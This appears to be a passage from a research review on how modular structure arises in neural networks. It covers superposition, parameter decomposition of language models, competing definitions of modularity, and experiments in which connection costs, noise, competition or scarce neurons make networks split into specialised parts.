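Networks can represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and most neurons contribute to several features. Measures that group or remove whole neurons can therefore miss separate mechanisms that share neurons.

Two linear hidden units are enough to show the problem. Suppose they represent three features, of which only one is ever present at a time:

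| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1 | 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Sport | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The network can compute an output for each feature by multiplying the two activities by the values in that feature's row, adding the results, and setting negative totals to zero. The right output is then 1 and the other two are 0, so the network does three jobs without interference. But two units can't be divided into three groups. Removing unit 1 deletes medicine and weakens both law and sport by a quarter. Removing unit 2 leaves medicine intact but makes law and sport indistinguishable. A researcher who tested only the units would conclude that the jobs are entangled.

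Kumar and colleagues see superposition as a likely consequence of fractured and entangled circuits. The example shows that it can also store separate features efficiently. To tell which is true of a real network, researchers need to intervene on something other than whole neurons.

### Looking for parts in the parameters

Parameter decomposition is one way to do this. It splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple parts:

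Wx = u₁(v₁·x) + u₂(v₂·x) + …

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) explains that each part reads one direction v from the input x and writes one direction u to the output. There can be more parts than neurons, so the method could separate medicine, law and sport in the example.

Many such sums give the same matrix, so the method needs a way to choose among them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires the parts to add up to the original weights, to be simple, and to be needed on as few inputs as possible. Removing the parts that an input doesn't need should not change the network's output.

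Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made this last test stricter. For each input, their method searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal does the most damage. This helps catch parts that cancel each other. If one part adds 5 and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shows that the network depends on the pair.

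They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Most parts had roles that people could describe. In the attention layers, parts typically spanned several heads, so studying one head at a time would have split them. One part responded to certain forms of the verb "to be" and worked with another to detect phrases such as "it is". They also used their understanding of the parts to edit by hand how the model predicted emotions.

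This is good evidence that a model trained in the ordinary way has specialized parts that are hard to see in its neurons. But Bushnaq and colleagues call a network modular if distinct parts do different things on different inputs, which is a weaker condition than having a few broad groups. The parts they found are very small, and though they devised a way to cluster them into larger components, they rarely needed it because the parts usually made sense on their own.

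The method also rewards decompositions in which few parts are active, so finding one is partly a result of the search itself. Running the same search on untrained and shuffled networks would provide a null model. The results should be compared by how many parts each input needs and how well the model still performs after parts are removed. Readable descriptions are not enough, since random transformers can yield those too.

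### One network, several verdicts

Much of the disagreement about modularity would remain even if everyone studied the same network, because people define modularity differently. For example, whether the feed-forward network with two adders counts as modular depends largely on the definition.

| Test of modularity | Result for the two adders |
|---|---|
| Stronger connections within groups than between them | Probably passes |
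| Separate weights for each sum | Passes |
| One set of weights for both sums | Fails |
| Each concept represented only once | Fails |
| Few parts needed for any one input | Probably passes, with one sum at a time |

In Kumar and colleagues' terms, this network is fractured but hardly entangled. It has two good modules, in the sense of groups that each do one job and depend little on the rest, but its fault is that both do the same job.

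The choice of null model can also reverse the conclusion. Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on digits with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The average cut, which is lower for more clusterable networks, was 10.2 to 10.4 before training, 9.06 after training, and 6.50 when the trained weights were shuffled. Training therefore made these networks more clusterable, but they were still less clusterable than networks with the same weights arranged at random.

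Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, studied a small model that processes information over many steps. They found that how specialized a group is can also change from moment to moment, depending on when information flows between groups.

The unit of analysis matters most for the 2023 study of transformers, in which Zhang and colleagues put each T5 neuron into exactly one group according to its incoming weights. Csordás and colleagues point out that a neuron can act as a mere wire, shared by two functions that use different weights. Any method that assigns such a neuron to only one function will misplace part of its work. T5 could therefore have had an early partition among its weights or features that showed only faintly in the neuron groups. It could also have had stable groups of neurons with similar inputs but quite different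 effects on the model's predictions.

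## What makes networks more or less modular

Researchers have made networks far more modular than ordinary training usually does by changing the task during training, penalizing connections, limiting the number of neurons, or adding noise or competition. If one of these pressures also operates in ordinary pre-training, it could explain why a functional partition forms. To support the coarse-to-fine claim, it would also have to act early and affect broad functions before narrow ones.

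### Changing goals and conflicting jobs

The best-known proposal comes from simulated evolution, in which a program randomly changes a population of networks and copies those that perform best. Kashtan and Alon reported in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005) that modules appear if the goal keeps changing but each new goal combines the same sub-goals. In one task, a network looked for certain patterns in the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image. The goal switched between detecting whether both halves contained a pattern and detecting whether at least one half did.

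The networks evolved a module for each sub-goal, so when the goal switched, only the connections between modules had to change. Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeatedly switching goals leads the population toward networks that are a few changes away from solving any of them.

Modularity falls when the goals stop varying, according to the review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012). *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) notes that under a constant goal, even a network that starts out modular soon loses its modules while its performance improves. This happens because there are so many possible connections between modules that adding one of them nearly always improves performance slightly.

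The effect is also fragile. Random goal changes don't produce it, and *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015) points out that it appears only at certain rates of change and not in every type of network. Language models get little of this pressure because each pre-training batch mixes many kinds of text, so the overall goal hardly changes from step to step.

Conflict between tasks is a more plausible cause of modularity in language models, because it doesn't require the goal to change. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010), Espinosa-Soto and Wagner simulated networks of genes that had to produce new activity patterns while preserving old ones. Modules evolved because they kept the patterns from interfering with each other. Han and colleagues explain the domain-specific neurons in language models in the same way.

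But a network with several jobs doesn't always become modular. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) applied Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's measure to simulated gene networks with alternating targets. Modularity did not rise under any combination of settings, or in a version where only half of the relevant genes had changing targets. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's simulation differed in several ways, including that its targets applied at the same time.

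### A price on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and penalized connections instead. The penalty was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with the neurons placed to minimize that sum. The task was to detect whether both halves of the eight-pixel image contained a target pattern. Clune and colleagues ran evolution 50 times with the penalty and 50 times without it, for 25,000 generations each.

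| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs in which the best two-way split separates left and right inputs | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a neuron that solves each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |

The difference in Q probably overstates the effect. Networks evolved with a cost had fewer connections, and a search finds a higher Q in sparser graphs by chance. The cost also raised Q, though by less, on a task that needed all the pixels together and had no separate halves. The last two rows are better evidence of functional modules.

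Networks evolved with a cost also adapted faster. When the goal changed from detecting patterns on both sides to detecting a pattern on either side, they typically needed 3 generations to solve the new task, compared with 65 for networks evolved without a cost. The first group kept the cost after the change and the second never had one, so these experiments don't show whether modules would survive if the cost were removed.

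To find out why selecting for performance alone didn't produce modules, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. Networks with perfect performance appeared throughout this range, including many with high connection costs and low modularity. Among these perfect networks, lower cost went with higher modularity only at the low end of the cost range. Selection for performance alone therefore didn't favor modular networks.

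In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) found that networks with a connection cost evolved both modules and a hierarchy, while networks without one did not become hierarchical even when the task was. A task with broad and narrow levels is therefore not enough to give a network modules at both levels, at least under simulated evolution.

Connection costs also make networks more modular under gradient descent. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained small networks to move through grids using reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. They penalized weights more heavily on longer connections and periodically swapped neurons within a layer to shorten the important ones. As they increased the penalty, the networks split into one part for moving left and right and another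 for moving up and down. In three-dimensional grids, a third part handled the remaining direction. The networks earned somewhat less reward as a result.

The split was sometimes incomplete. When the network had to reach the correct key out of two, both parts kept using the input that identified the key, because both needed it.

Soligo and colleagues pruned the weakest connections, then removed the penalty for the last third of training. We therefore can't tell from the final modules whether gradient descent would keep the parts separate if it could freely reconnect them.

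### Small blocks and separate inputs

Béna and Goodman found that two blocks of neurons with few connections between them did not reliably specialize in one digit each. In their 2025 study, they looked for conditions under which the blocks would. Instead of searching for important weights, as they had earlier, they used ablation. They trained a classifier on both 25-neuron blocks, then removed one block and measured the loss of accuracy. Specialization again rose sharply only when Q was close to its maximum.

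Blocks were more likely to specialize when resources were scarce. When each block received only its own digit, the number of cross-connections mattered most. When both blocks received both digits, they specialized only if a block had too few neurons to recognize both. A large language model has millions of neurons but also far more to learn, so it is unclear whether it is short of neurons in this sense.

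Specialization also depended on the data. When the two digits were often the same, the blocks did not specialize, because one digit largely revealed the other. Blocks specialized more when they received letters from two separate sets.

The design of the output had a less obvious effect. With separate outputs, the more confident block determined the answer, and often one block ended up making all the decisions. That block had to recognize both digits, so it looked unspecialized, while the other block supplied it with information. Béna and Goodman point out that this is arguably a division of labor, although their measures don't detect it.

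Specialization also varied while the network processed a single pair of digits. In densely connected networks, specialization dropped as soon as the blocks began to communicate. When the digits appeared at different times, both blocks first specialized in whichever digit was visible. These changes happened over a few processing steps rather than over training, so they don't show when modules form.

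### Why identical modules can stay alike

Modules can also fail to specialize because nothing makes them different. Jarvis and colleagues studied linear modules in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (2023), starting from the observation that building a network from separate modules doesn't guarantee that they will have separate functions.

The linear theory shows how this can happen. Suppose two linear modules receive the same inputs and the network adds their outputs. Let a₁ and a₂ be how much of one mode each module has learned, and s the mode's full strength. Under the theory's usual assumptions, they follow

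τ da₁/dt = 2a₁(s − a₁ − a₂) and τ da₂/dt = 2a₂(s − a₁ − a₂)

Both amounts always grow by the same percentage, so their ratio never changes. If they start at 0.010 and 0.009, the first module ends up with 53% of the mode and the second with 47%. The same applies to every other mode, so each module learns part of every mode. A ranking of the modules by their share of a mode would stay the same from the first step, and a researcher could mistake that for an early division of work.

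If neurons can't have negative activity, penalizing activity can favor representing two variables with separate neurons. Dorrell and colleagues argue that the variables' joint range, meaning which pairs of values can occur together, determines whether they get separate neurons.

For example, suppose two neurons must represent x and y, which each range from −1 to 1 and average zero. Separate neurons could have activities x + 1 and y + 1, where the added constant prevents negative values. Mixed neurons could have activities (x + y)/√2 + c and (x − y)/√2 + c, where c is the smallest constant that prevents negative values. A final layer could read x and y from either pair with equally large weights. Both pairs also have the same total variance, so their average squared activity differs only because of the squares of the constants.

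| Pairs of values that occur | Squared constants, separate neurons | Squared constants, mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, including both variables at their extremes | 2 | 4 |
| Only pairs whose sizes add up to 1 or less | 2 | 1 |

Separate neurons are more efficient in the first case and mixed neurons in the second. The constants depend on the most extreme pairs of values that occur, however rare. So separating two correlated variables can still be more efficient if every extreme combination sometimes occurs.

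### Noise that grows with activity

Some kinds of noise can also make networks more modular. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained a network with four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each output was a different function of one input, so the network could have used four separate channels. With ordinary training, it mixed the inputs in earlier layers and unmixed them in later ones. Adding equally strong noise to every neuron didn't change this, but adding noise that grew with a neuron's activity made the network form four separate channels.

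Qian and colleagues derived a penalty with much the same effect as the noise:

penalty = sum over neurons of (squared activity × sum of squared outgoing weights)

Equally strong noise acts like a penalty on the squared weights alone. Rotating the hidden layer doesn't change that penalty, so the layer is as free to rotate as in the linear theory, and mixing doesn't increase the penalty. In networks with ReLU-like neurons, mixing does increase the activity-dependent penalty, but the corresponding noise did not produce channels in a linear network.

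Dropout, which switched off 5% of neurons at random, also produced channels, because switching off a more active neuron disturbs the network more. This may be another reason, besides duplicate neurons, why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable.

The channels formed only when the network had enough different training examples, and the number it needed grew exponentially with the number of channels. Qian and colleagues estimate that if one channel needs m examples, D channels need roughly D × mᴰ. With m = 10, that is about 40,000 examples for four channels and 6 million for six. A network designed to keep the channels separate could need as few as 10 examples.

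The researchers tested whether modules help with new combinations of inputs by building networks with two separate channels from the start. They trained the networks on a bell-shaped function of two inputs, using only cases where both inputs had the same sign. In most runs, the two-channel networks did just as well when the signs differed, while fully connected networks did much worse. Two or three of the 20 two-channel networks learned a different function that fitted the training cases equally well.

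These results suggest that modules can help a network combine familiar parts in new ways if the modules match the parts of the task. They don't show that networks whose modules emerged during training get the same benefit. Qian and colleagues tested such networks for resistance to noise and found that the networks did better than ones trained with an ordinary weight penalty. That is less surprising, since the modular networks were trained with a penalty designed to limit the damage from noise.

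### Modules that compete for images

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of an image classifier into modules and kept only the most active one switched on for each image. They rewarded the network for having one module much more active than the others on each image, and for using all modules about equally across images. Neither reward used the class labels.

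A network with four modules reached 57.8% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a main module about three times as often as expected by chance. Competition can therefore produce broad groups without anyone specifying them, although the method specifies the number of modules and how evenly the network uses them.

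Ablation gave mixed evidence that the modules were specialized. Removing a module lowered accuracy by 22.4 percentage points on its own classes and 11.4 points on the others, a gap of 11.0. But an ordinary network divided into four blocks had nearly the same gap, 10.6. The evidence was stronger in the next layer, where the gap was 18.2 points for the modular network and 6.8 for the ordinary one.

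The study also describes a hierarchy that goes from coarse to fine as the number of modules increases. Of the pairs of classes that shared a module in a network with four modules, 28% also shared one in a network with eight, compared with 14% by chance. A perfect split of a 25-class module into equal halves would keep only 48% of its pairs together, so the match is well above chance but less than halfway from chance to a perfect split. From eight modules to 16, the match is about halfway.

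The comparison shows that images can be grouped at several scales and that the chosen number of modules affects which scale appears. But Rossigneux and Haroun trained these networks separately, so it doesn't show that a network forms the broad groups first. Testing that would mean following a single 16-module network through training and checking whether related modules start out handling the same broad group.

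### What "natural" can mean

People who call modularity a natural solution may mean that ordinary training produces it, that modular solutions have lower loss, or that it arises only under some extra pressure.

Some networks become modular through ordinary training. Dobs and colleagues' network separated faces from objects, and Csordás and colleagues' networks learned two separate adders, although training didn't reward the separation. But a task with separable parts isn't enough to make a network modular, as Qian and colleagues' ordinary network mixed four unrelated functions.

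There is less evidence that the loss itself favors modules. It would do so only if a modular network performed better than the best non-modular network with the same resources, and Clune and colleagues found networks of both kinds that performed perfectly. Béna and Goodman's smallest blocks come closest to meeting this condition. Each has too few neurons to recognize both digits, so the loss favors splitting the digits between the blocks.

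Most of the strongest effects are evidence only for the third meaning. Connection costs, activity-dependent noise, competition, and Tomoda and colleagues' penalty on shared information all add something to the basic task. Pruning and clustered starting weights also made networks more clusterable, but this does not show that the loss favors clusters. The line between ordinary training and extra pressure is not sharp, though, because many people use dropout for reasons unrelated to modularity.

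### Whether any of these pressures acts early

None of these causes clearly predicts that broad groups form early in training. Changing goals work through many repeated switches. Interference can begin only when a network has learned enough of two tasks for them to conflict, so the groups should form after the network has started to learn both. A shortage of neurons should also matter more as a network learns more. Soligo and colleagues can't test for early modules, because they introduced their penalty between 20% and 30% of the way through the first stage of training.

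Qian and colleagues' findings suggest that partitions form late, though they varied the number of different examples, not the length of training. In a single pass through the data, a network sees many different examples only after many steps. If a partition with many parts also required many different examples in that setting, it would take a long time to appear.

Groups could form much sooner when blocks of a network receive different inputs, because those blocks can start to diverge at the first training step, whether or not a division helps with the task. In a mixture-of-experts model, even an untrained router tends to send different words to different experts, and each expert then learns from its own share of the text. This could help explain early groups in Switch Transformer, but not in T5, where every neuron in a layer receives every token.
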